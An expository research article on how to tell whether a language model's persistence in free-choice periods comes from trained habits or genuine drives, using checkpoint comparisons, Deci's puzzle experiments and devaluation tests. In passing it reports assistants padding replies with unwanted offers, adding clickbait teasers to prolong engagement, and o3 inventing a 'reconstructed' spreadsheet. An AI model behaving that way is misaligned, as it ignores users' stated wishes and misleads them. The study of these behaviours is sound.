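# Comparing base, instruction-tuned and RL-trained models to separate trained defaults from drives

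## Training stages and the free-choice test

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and AI assistants are language models that have gone through several further rounds of training. Researchers use stage comparison to find out where an assistant's behavior comes from. They take checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training, put each in the same situation, and see which ones show the behavior. The behavior here is persistence, which means that a model continues an activity during a free-choice period, when nobody asks anything of it and it has several options, including stopping.

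A model may persist in an activity because of a trained default, a response pattern that training made likely whatever the activity is. It may also have a drive, which here means a disposition toward one particular activity that survives changes of format, some penalty for choosing it, and the removal of trained defaults. The term does not imply feeling. Defaults and drives can look the same in a single transcript from a finished assistant. Few researchers have compared training stages specifically to separate the two, so much of the evidence is indirect and comes from related work.

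### How an assistant is made

Language models are first trained to predict text. Developers gather text from the web, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on post-training. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, to give more probability to the token that really came next. The result is a base model, which has been rewarded only for plausible continuation. According to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), developers add an end marker to every training text, so a base model learns to end where texts tend to end. It learns when a job is done only to the extent that those texts show it.

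Everything after the base model is post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict the answers. The method is still next-token prediction, as Barolo notes; only the text is different. Write $x$ for a prompt, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the tokens of its example answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. The loss on that one example, which SFT adds up over all examples and minimizes, is

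$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The sum covers only the answer's tokens, so the model is trained to predict the assistant's text but not the user's. The result is an instruction-tuned model. SFT rewards the model for imitating the example answers token by token, including their mannerisms. If most example answers end with an offer of further help, the model will tend to end its answers that way too.

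Imitation says little about which of two passable answers is better. Preference training adds that information. Human annotators, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the winner $y_w$ more likely relative to the loser $y_l$. The simplest widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } g(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

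The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The quantity $g(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer $y$ has become since the stage began, and the loss falls as $g$ rises for the winner relative to the loser. The loss compares whole answers, so it doesn't identify which feature made one of them win. If longer answers win more often, training will favor length itself. Lambert lists verbosity and telling users what they want to hear among the known side effects of optimizing for approval.

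In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common form of the objective, to be maximized, is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the score and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the reference. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network that developers fit to preference pairs; this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Or it may be a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs some code, in which case the term is RL with verifiable rewards. A reward model favors what raters would probably like, while a checker favors whatever passes the check. The drift penalty, where a recipe uses one, matters for comparing stages: a habit from SFT that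 the score neither favors nor punishes will probably still be there in the RL-trained model.

Post-training recipes differ in the order of their stages and in how much they use each one. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a model's use of what it represents internally, followed OLMo 2 7B through SFT, DPO and then RL. Apertus 1.5 8B, however, went through RL before DPO and had a further alignment stage at the end. By Lambert's figures, the Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million example answers and about a million preference comparisons, but only about 10,000 items for RL. More recent recipes rely much more on RL. "The RL-trained version" can therefore mean quite different things for different developers' models.

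Post-training also puts the text in a fixed format. A chat template is the set of markers that show which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Software joins the conversation into one long string, with a marker opening each speaker's turn, and the model extends the string. Templates differ even between models with the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts instruction markers around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B labels each speaker by role. Such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

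The marker at the end of the string complicates a test of persistence because it prompts the model for an assistant message even when there is nothing left to do. Unlike a person in a waiting room, who can sit still, a chat model will nearly always write something when given its turn. An experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand what kind of message counts as stopping.

Lambert illustrates the effect of post-training with one unfinished sentence, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues by listing Jeb Bush as governor of Florida that year and John McCain as a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on that base, answers in a full sentence as if to a question, adds the dates of Bush's two terms, and stops. In an example from 2026 University of Washington course slides, a base model given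 "What is 2+2?" in a question-and-answer layout replied "Four", added that differentiating it gives zero, and then produced a passage in Chinese about how fast one would have to move to catch up with light. The post-trained model answered that 2 + 2 equals 4 and stopped.

In both pairs, the base model keeps writing because it has not reached a point where that kind of text would normally end. This is no reason to think it likes senators or relativity. Language models easily continue without a request, so the interesting question is what they write when they do.

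### Deci's puzzle experiments

Psychologists had a similar problem with people. Around 1970, the dominant behaviorist view explained action by external rewards and punishments, but it explained play and exploration poorly. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, proposed a way to measure motivation that does not depend on outside reward. His 1971 paper, *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, counts people as intrinsically motivated when they receive "no apparent rewards except the activity itself".

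*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the first experiment. Twenty-four participants came for three sessions, at least a day apart, and worked on Soma puzzles, fitting three-dimensional pieces together to match a drawing. Partway through a session, the experimenter told the participant to do more puzzles, read magazines, or do anything else, then left the room for eight minutes on the pretext of fetching more materials. A hidden observer recorded how many seconds the participant spent on the puzzles.

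The groups differed only in payment. In the second session, half of the participants earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved, while the others were unpaid and didn't know about any payment. In the third session, the experimenter told the paid group that there was no money left. The main comparison was between the free periods of the first and third sessions, when neither group expected to be paid.

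Theories of the time predicted that time on the puzzles would rise with payment and return to its starting level once payment stopped. Deci predicted that it would fall below that level, because people who had been paid would come to see the puzzles as something to do for money. The paid group's time did fall relative to the unpaid group's. Zviran's *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary and a weaker source, puts the paid group at roughly three and a half to four minutes in the first session, five while money was offered, and two and a half to three afterwards. With so few participants, the effect was only marginally significant. A third experiment used the same design with praise instead of money, and praise did not reduce the time.

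*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies and supported the earlier finding about payment. Rewards for engaging in a task, for completing it and for doing it well lowered free-choice motivation by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively. Deci and Ryan were not neutral, since they had built a theory on this effect and a rival meta-analysis had dismissed it as a myth. For language models, the effect of payment matters less than the way Deci measured interest.

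Time spent on the puzzles served as a sign of intrinsic motivation by a process of elimination. As Ryan and colleagues define the measure, participants are alone, believe nobody is watching, have other things to do, are free to do them, and have no incentive to continue. Without pay, instructions or an audience, the activity itself seems to be the best remaining reason to continue. Even people can have other reasons, though, and sometimes keep at a task because they put pressure on themselves. Ryan and colleagues also doubt that a free period in the middle of a session is really free, since participants may think they still have to perform. Deci's 1972 follow-up studies moved the free period to the end of the session.

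Deci wrote that the interest "might be either innate or learned". With an animal or a person, a skeptic can always attribute the behavior to some forgotten reward, an explanation that Ryan and colleagues reasonably call unsatisfactory, since nobody can check it. With a language model, the history of reward is a matter of record. Developers trained it on a great many examples to produce certain kinds of text in certain settings. That training still acts through the weights during the free period, even when the experimenter has withdrawn the instruction and the audience and nobody is offering a reward.

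### The word-puzzle example

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI ran in repeated cycles under a prompt that included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want." The rest of the prompt is less neutral, because it calls the model an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and requires it to choose what to explore. A new cycle also starts as soon as the last one ends, so the model cannot stop for good. The experiment used only finished assistants, so it cannot show at which stage of training a behavior appeared.

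A simpler case is closer to Deci's design. For ten turns, a user asks a model for a word puzzle, such as an anagram with a clue, and the model writes one. The user then says that the task is over and that the model may do anything it likes, or stop. The model writes an eleventh puzzle, and a twelfth on the next turn.

This counts as persistence on Deci's measure because nobody required the extra puzzles and other activities were available. But it has at least four possible interpretations.

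- The model is continuing the pattern of the text. Ten puzzles in a row make an eleventh a likely continuation, much as one office-holder of 2006 led to the next. One sentence of permission may not outweigh ten turns of precedent. Ten limericks would have had the same effect.
- The model is offering more help. The user wanted puzzles a moment ago, and training has made it likely that an assistant responds to an open-ended message with more of what the user seemed to want. On this reading the permission to do anything works as one more request, only a vague one.
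- The model is elaborating by habit. Post-training favored full replies over short ones, so the turn gets filled, and puzzles are the nearest material to fill it with. A model like this would also pad out a goodbye.
- The model prefers puzzles. It would go on with them more than with a comparison activity, a second task of matched length and format such as writing short recipes, and would return to them when something else was just as easy.

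The first three readings count as trained defaults in the broad sense, although the pull of a repeated pattern comes from the prediction stage, before the model is trained as an assistant. Only the fourth would count as a drive. More than one reading can be true at once. A model might have a slight preference for puzzles and a strong habit of filling its turn, and the transcript would show only their combined effect.

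Comparing versions of a model from different training stages might separate the explanations, because the habits enter at different times. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so if it also keeps writing puzzles, the pattern of the text is probably enough to explain them. Persistence that first appears after SFT or preference training, and is equally strong for recipes, suggests helpfulness or elaboration. Persistence that is specific to puzzles and remains after allowing for these other explanations may reflect a preference. Anyone can look for it in model families such as *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers released checkpoints from every stage.

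## What would make persistence a drive

An experimenter can tell a trained default from a drive by changing the conditions and seeing whether the model still persists. For the model that wrote an eleventh word puzzle after the user had said the task was over, the experimenter could replace the ten earlier puzzles with ten recipes. If a trained default produced the eleventh puzzle, the model will write an eleventh recipe. A model with a drive toward puzzles would not write the extra recipe, but it would still write extra puzzles if the conversation had a different layout or if each extra puzzle incurred a small penalty.

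Suppose the model continues with puzzles in 70 out of 100 free-choice periods. If it also continues with recipes in 70 out of 100, a default is enough to explain why it continues with puzzles. If it continues with recipes in only 30, some of its persistence is specific to puzzles. A later section covers how to estimate that part properly. Even this puzzle-specific persistence may not be a drive, because habits can also be specific, such as always eating popcorn at the cinema.

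### The argument from origin

Comparing training stages invites a quick argument:

1. The base model does not persist with puzzles.
2. The post-trained model does.
3. So post-training caused the persistence.
4. So the persistence is only a habit.

The first two steps are observations, and they are only as reliable as the comparison behind them. A base model, for example, may fail to persist just because the chat format is unfamiliar. The third step is reasonable when the checkpoints come from one training run and are tested in the same situation, although post-training may have brought out a tendency that the base model had but didn't show.

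The fourth step fails because it relies on the unstated premise that anything training produces is a habit. This is plainly false of people. A woman who picked up crosswords from her father at breakfast, and now does one on every train journey, likes crosswords even though she wasn't born liking them.

*Facilitating Internalization*, a study in the tradition of Deci and Ryan, distinguishes two ways a person can take in a motive from outside. In introjection, the person adopts a rule without accepting it as their own, and it continues to act as an inner pressure. In integration, the motive becomes part of what the person values. Both start outside the person, so knowing where a motive came from isn't enough to tell which has occurred.

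The argument also fails in reverse. If the base model already persists with puzzles, assistant training can't have put the tendency there, but this doesn't show that the tendency is the model's own, because base models are also trained, on a huge amount of text that people wrote. The model might only be repeating the pattern of the ten earlier puzzles. Or it might be imitating a certain kind of writer. Somebody who has posted ten anagrams in a forum thread for fun will probably post an eleventh, and a model that continues the thread might be reproducing that person's fondness for anagrams.

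*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) illustrates the difference between a character's desires and a player's with a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Callum plays Cadenza the Bard and Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. To predict what Callum will say as the Bard, Roberta has to think about what the Bard wants. The players also have desires of their own, such as keeping the game going and having a good time. When a base model continues the forum thread, the puzzle fan is in the Bard's position. The eleventh puzzle doesn't show whether anything is in Callum's position.

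Knowing where a habit came from still helps in deciding which explanation to test first, since the habits enter at different stages of training. But two models could pick up puzzle-writing from the same data and still differ in whether a new layout stops it, and only experiments on their current behavior would show that difference.

### Persistence without interest

People can also persist in a free-choice period without liking the activity. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe two tenth-grade girls who spend the same weekend studying the same biology book. One wants to become a vet and studies willingly, while the other studies mainly because her parents press her to. Measuring how long each girl studies would not reveal this difference.

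Ryan, Koestner and Deci studied this problem in three experiments in 1991. They compared ego-involved people, whose self-esteem depended on doing well, with task-involved people, whose attention was on the activity itself. In the first experiment, participants received positive feedback, and the ego-involved group then persisted less in the free-choice period than the task-involved group. In the second, the feedback did not confirm that participants had done well, and the ego-involved group persisted more. In the third, which compared positive feedback with no feedback, the ego-involved group tended to persist less than the task-involved group after positive feedback and more without it.

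This makes sense if the ego-involved participants were trying to prove something. Praise gave them that proof, so they could stop. Without it they kept trying, and by Deci's original measure they would have looked like the people who enjoyed the task most.

Participants' self-reports helped distinguish the two motives. Persistence went with reported interest, enjoyment and a feeling of choice among task-involved participants, but not among ego-involved ones. The feedback also helped, because persistence that depends on whether someone has received praise is probably motivated by praise.

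The second clue is more useful for language models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five finished assistants, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the models were asked twice. They also predicted choices in separate sessions: when a model consistently chose one task over another, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average.

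The models' self-reports may not reflect their own motivation. Across 60 tasks, their ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's guesses about what would motivate a typical human. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people had expected of humans but not of language models. A text model can't volunteer at a shelter, so that rating most likely comes from human writing about shelters. Nahum and colleagues leave open which training stage produces these patterns, though they suggest that models learn about human motivation mostly from ordinary text. A model that says it enjoys puzzles could also be drawing on human writing, so a questionnaire can't do for models what it did for the 1991 participants.

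An experimenter can still copy the feedback manipulation. If the puzzles come from a habit of helping, the model should stop once the user convincingly says they have enough.

### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists had to distinguish motives by behavior alone. Their standard method is outcome devaluation. The experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for a reward, makes the reward unattractive on a separate occasion, and then checks whether the animal still performs the action.

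Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then taught half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the experimenters produced the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

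The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. The test gave no food, so they couldn't have learned during it that the lever now led to something nasty. They must have connected the lever with the pellets, and the pellets with being ill. The rats averse to the free food served as a control. They had also been sick and learned an aversion, so sickness alone doesn't explain the difference.

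This result is also a counterexample to the fourth step of the argument from origin. The experimenters had trained the lever pressing from scratch with rewards, and it was still goal-directed, meaning it depended on the current value of its outcome.

A habit, by contrast, doesn't depend on the animal wanting the outcome. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that keep pressing a lever for pellets they would refuse to eat, because the lever and the box trigger the response. Long training often turns an action into a habit, but the amount of training alone doesn't determine whether one forms. In one experiment Bouton reviews, rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, while other procedures produce a habit after about 360. The difference in that experiment depended on how predictable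 the reward was. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain.

People have habits of this kind too. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave moviegoers popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. Participants disliked the stale popcorn, including those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema. Those with a strong habit still ate about 63% of their box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale, while those with weak habits ate significantly less when it was stale. The strong-habit group ate slightly less of the stale popcorn, but the difference was not significant, and with 98 people in the cinema the study could have missed a small effect.

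People with strong popcorn habits ate less of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a meeting room, and in a second study eating with the other hand also broke the habit. Devaluation and a change of format therefore work well together as tests. If behavior changes with the value of its outcome only in a new setting, the old setting was probably driving it.

### Devaluation for a language model

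The first difficulty with a model is deciding what the outcome is. A rat presses a lever to get a pellet, which is easy to spoil. But a drive toward writing puzzles would be a drive toward the activity, so making the puzzles useless may not weaken it, just as many people do jigsaws knowing that the pieces will go back in the box.

So the experimenter has to remove different things in separate versions of the test. In one, the user doesn't benefit, because they say that they have no use for more puzzles and won't read them. In another, the text is no longer a puzzle, for example because the model learns that software will print the answer beside every anagram. The explanations from the word-puzzle example predict different results across these versions.

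| What produces the puzzles | User has no use for them | Answers appear beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the pattern, or filling the turn | Continue | Continue |
| An aim of helping the user | Fall off | Fall off |
| A drive toward making puzzles | Continue | Fall off |

These are predictions, and the last row holds only if the disposition is toward solving. A disposition toward shuffling letters would persist even with the answers printed. The experimenter should therefore specify in advance which feature the disposition is toward, because otherwise any result could be interpreted as a drive.

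The animal experiments suggest two precautions. In several of the studies that Balleine and colleagues review, rats reduced their lever pressing only after they had tasted the spoiled food again. Until then they seemed to be pressing out of habit, but they may not have registered that the food had changed. A model should likewise see one spoiled puzzle before the test and answer a question about it, so that the experimenter knows the information is available to it. No spoiled puzzles should appear during the free-choice period, for the same reason that the rats got no food.

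The experiment also needs a control for general discouragement. Nahum and colleagues found that telling models a task was meaningless reduced their effort, performance and answer length. They put the same sentence before every kind of task, so the drop wasn't specific to one activity. A model told that its puzzles are pointless might write less of everything, or it might interpret the remark as a suggestion to stop.

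*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse twice, once after it had filled up on the flavor it had previously earned and once after it had filled up on a different flavor. The equivalent for a model is to spoil the puzzles in some runs and the recipes in others, with wording as similar as possible. Puzzle-writing should fall only when the puzzles are spoiled.

The nearest existing experiment with a model is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigated a small text maze. In one version, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it picked up the key in all 100 runs. In another version there was no door, so the key was useless, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Most of the key-collecting therefore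 depended on whether the key was useful, as goal-directed action does.

Some attraction to the key remained. In the maze without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key, though only about 3% of moves were wrong, and some of those would head that way by chance. But in a third maze, with two equally short routes, the model took the key in 67% of runs even though the key was useless there. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze with no key (71% against 76%). Perhaps the word "key" prompts the model to collect it because keys in stories and games are usually worth having.

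This is only indirect evidence about drives, because the prompt assigned the goal, the model had no free-choice period, and the researchers tested one finished model. It does suggest that the same model can combine goal-directed behavior with a leftover tendency that doesn't depend on the outcome's value, and that a devaluation test should more often reduce the behavior than stop it completely.

### Whether a text predictor can have a drive

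Some philosophers would object to the word "drive" before any test began. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects their conclusion about meaning but allows that chatbots may well lack ordinary desires to express anything. A reward model tracks what crowd workers liked on average, which is not the same as wanting to tell somebody something. On this view, a model that writes puzzles is predicting text, and calling this a "drive" only describes it in human terms.

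The functional reply is that a drive is defined as a pattern in what the model does across different conditions, which requires no intention or feeling. Prediction produces every output, both recipes and puzzles, so it can't by itself explain why there are more puzzles. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make the point with two imaginary systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction doesn't explain why the first answers questions about whisking eggs badly. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) defends its behavioral findings in the same way, arguing that the mechanism alone doesn't predict that three differently trained models would diverge. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that human speech also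 comes from neural mechanisms of some sort.

Grzankowski and colleagues would only partly accept this reply, because they think history partly determines what a thing is. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers went on to develop it as one. People use WD-40 to loosen hinges, but its makers designed it to displace water and never changed it much, so in Grzankowski and colleagues' view it is still a water displacer. By that standard, a taste for puzzles that arose as a side effect of training would not be part of what the model is for. That may be right, but the definition of a drive concerns what the model does, so a side effect counts.

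The objection from role play is harder to answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, argues that researchers use words like "preference" too freely, because a model has no single character and will take on many roles when prompted. If a model keeps writing puzzles as the helpful assistant but not as a grumpy pirate, it's unclear whose preference the experiment has found. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find the model's behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

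Researchers can partly test this objection by changing the role the model plays. Persistence that appears across many roles would be a good candidate for a drive of the model, while persistence that appears only in the assistant role would at most be a feature of that role.

### Tests for a drive

Counting how many puzzles a model does is a poor test because an activity can be frequent and still easy to disrupt. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, a paper on conditioned behavior, compares the rate of a response to the speed of a moving body and treats its resistance to disruption as a separate property. In that account, resistance depends mainly on how the surrounding situation relates to reward. If something similar holds for models, any activity could be hard to interrupt in a chat layout where the model was often rewarded during training. Every test therefore also has to include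 the comparison activity.

Tests of effort also have to separate unwillingness from inability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this with a ratio:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is the score on a task, $\pi$ is the model's actual behavior, $\pi_0$ is random choice, and $\Pi_c$ contains all the ways of acting that the model's abilities allow. A value of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The study estimated these abilities from smaller tasks. Models measured a toy block many times when that was the whole task, but fewer times when this was one step in building a tower. The study covers only goals that the prompt assigned. The same correction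 for ability would work for puzzles. A researcher could first ask the model for harder and harder puzzles, then see how far it goes when nobody asks.

The following five tests each have a result that would count against a drive.

- Change of format: offer the same choice in a plain document, with the options in another order, or under another role. Arghal and colleagues found no significant change in their model's performance when they rotated or reflected the maze, though that concerned an assigned goal. It counts against a drive if the puzzles vanish, or if the model now persists with whichever activity comes first.
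- Added cost: make each puzzle use up turns that the model could spend on other things. It counts against a drive if a trivial cost ends the puzzles while the model goes on paying the same cost for recipes.
- Devaluation: spoil the feature that is supposed to matter, and check that the model has registered the change. It counts against a drive if the puzzles continue at the same rate.
- Return after interruption: ask some unrelated questions, then open another free-choice period. Everitt and colleagues did something similar by knocking down a tower of blocks partway through and seeing whether the model rebuilt it. It counts against a drive if the model returns to puzzles no more often than to recipes.
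- Extra effort: make each further puzzle harder than the last. Each one should also demand something new, because Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which looks like dedication in a simple count. It counts against a drive if the model gives up well below the difficulty it manages on request, and sooner than it does with recipes. A stated liking for puzzles can't replace this test. Nahum and colleagues did find that models put more effort into tasks they had rated as more motivating, but the link was moderate, with average correlations between 0.31 and 0.44.

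## Three assistant habits that can pass for persistence

Every test for a drive depends on counting how often a model continues an activity, so the tester has to decide what counts as continuing. Suppose that after ten word puzzles the user says the task is over, then answers every later message with "It's up to you." The model's first message gives a new anagram with a title, three graded hints and a worked solution, and asks whether the user would like a harder one. Its second message only asks whether the user prefers cryptic clues. In the third, it rewrites puzzle four because the user had found the clue confusing, and in the fourth it says a long goodbye.

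A careless count gives three or four turns and several hundred tokens of persistence, although only one message contains a new puzzle. The rest could come from habits that assistants pick up in post-training. Offers of further help add turns, long answers add tokens, and the habit of returning to the user's task makes it look as if the model freely chose to resume unfinished work.

### Offers of further help

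An offer such as "Would you like another one?" can distort the count in two ways. A coder may count the message as puzzle-writing although it contains no puzzle. Also, if the user says "sure", the next puzzle fulfills a request, so the free-choice period has ended even if the experimenter keeps counting.

Assistants sometimes make these offers to people who have made clear they don't want them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative design in chatbots, calls this interaction padding. In its example, a programmer has set the assistant to be concise and told it not to write out the full code yet, but it still asks whether it should rewrite the whole function.

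In March 2026, people on Twitter were complaining about a more annoying version, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.x models ended answers with clickbait, hinting at a further tip that the user would have to ask for. Some blamed reinforcement learning, which would produce such endings if it rewarded keeping users talking. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* tested this explanation by running the models without a system prompt (the instructions that a developer places before the conversation).

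The researcher first asked GPT-5.x models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers, and got none in 450 runs. With 95% confidence, the underlying rate is below about 0.7%. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then answered random questions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions for testing assistants. None of those 864 answers contained a teaser. The model that classified the answers flagged three by mistake, and the researcher reclassified them by hand.

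The timing was also evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause. Teasers seemed to appear in several models on the ChatGPT website at once. The yard question still produced them on March 16 but not on March 17. A new system prompt could easily cause such a sudden change in several models.

This is still an argument by elimination, because the researcher did not add ChatGPT's own system prompt and show that the teasers came back. The dating also relies on when people started tweeting about them. The researcher allows that reinforcement learning may have left the models easy to push into teasers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16 reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". The entry names only that model and doesn't specify whether OpenAI changed its weights or its prompt. A prompt change is possible, since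 OpenAI labeled a January change to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality a system prompt update.

So a habit that people blamed on reinforcement learning probably came from the prompt. Someone studying persistence in ChatGPT transcripts could make the same mistake and look for a training stage that caused the behavior when none did.

Models still made ordinary offers of help without a system prompt. In the same test, two small Gemini models proactively offered related work in 6% to 7% of answers, GPT-5.3 Chat and three Claude models in 16% to 19%, GPT-5.4 nano in 57% and GPT-5.4 mini in 71%. Since no system prompt requested these offers, they probably come from training.

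Such rates depend heavily on the coding method. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) searched GPT-5.4's answers to 383 purchase-oriented prompts for a list of phrases and found soft follow-up offers in only 4.31%. Differences in models and questions may explain much of the gap, but a phrase list also misses any offer whose wording is not on it, and the paper warns that its lists are not exhaustive.

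SFT and preference training could each teach a model to make offers. The study closest to a direct comparison of the stages, *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, suggests that the effect varies between developers. Jung, Mun and colleagues gave models posts from a Reddit forum for everyday questions and used OpenAI's o3 to classify every question in the replies. On a sample of 136 questions, o3 agreed well with human coders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

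One of Jung and colleagues' question categories combines suggestions, offers and requests. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-30B asked more such questions than their base models did, but the OLMo 2 13B base model asked more than either of its tuned versions. This may be because Reddit users often ask each other questions, and a base model continues the page in their style. Preference training can also discourage questions. Jung and colleagues cite an earlier replication of one model's training, in which preference data made questions rarer because the data contained few of them and annotators disliked them.

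The form of the questions is therefore more informative than their number. Human questions on the forum were typically brief and stood alone, while the models often ended a longer reply with a stock question such as "Would you like to know more about…?" A later section describes Olmo models that get stuck repeating such assistant phrases when they talk to themselves.

To keep offers out of the persistence count, a coder has to record both the offer and how the user responded to it. *CoWriter* (2026), a study of people and models writing together, uses a model to do this kind of annotation. The model copies out each question, choice, request for action or proposed next step, and notes whether the other party followed it up, quoting the relevant words of the reply. In the puzzle session, a puzzle that follows an accepted offer would count as requested. The coding is simpler if the user's fixed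 reply never accepts an offer.

A general rubric for engagement tactics would work less well here. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behavior in assistants, the judge gives a single true-or-false verdict on whether a message contains any uncalled-for tactic for prolonging the conversation. These tactics include withholding information the assistant could give at once and using phrases like "Try it and let me know!" An anagram without its answer withholds information by design, so a judge following this rubric might flag ordinary puzzles.

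### Returning to the user's task

In the example, the model returned to the user's task when it rewrote puzzle four. It might also have asked what theme the user wanted next, or checked its earlier answers for mistakes. The model may do all three only to finish a job, but because they involve puzzles, they could easily pass for a liking for puzzles.

Post-training may teach this habit. Most SFT examples pair a request with an answer that fulfills it, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives credit for completed tasks. Such training includes few conversations in which nothing needs doing.

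The best available evidence on free time comes from AI Village, a project by AI Digest in which several finished models work on their own computers, share a chat and receive a new goal every week or so. They sometimes get time off between goals. In July 2025, after four agents finished a contest to run the most profitable merchandise shop, the organizer told them it was over and they could do whatever they liked. According to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), they spent much of the next two days repairing their shops.

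It's hard to know how much of this the agents chose themselves. Viewers had pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in a single size, and had coached the agents through the repairs. The organizer had told the agents they could ignore viewers' suggestions, but an assistant with a habit of helping would probably not ignore a customer whose shirt didn't fit.

AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* gives more suggestive evidence from a free week in August 2025. Claude Opus 4 played the number game 2048, Claude Opus 4.1 worked through Sudoku puzzles, and o3 searched its browser history for a missing spreadsheet. When the organizers told o3 that the spreadsheet had never existed, it created a "reconstructed" one for the other agents to fill in from memory.

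Much of what the models did in the free week continued the assigned week before it, though anyone who saw only the free week might conclude that Claude models enjoy puzzles and o3 enjoys spreadsheets. The assigned week had been a contest to complete online games, including 2048, and o3 had spent that whole week looking for a spreadsheet too, according to AI Digest. There were exceptions to this pattern, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote an eight-part newsletter about AI in the free week.

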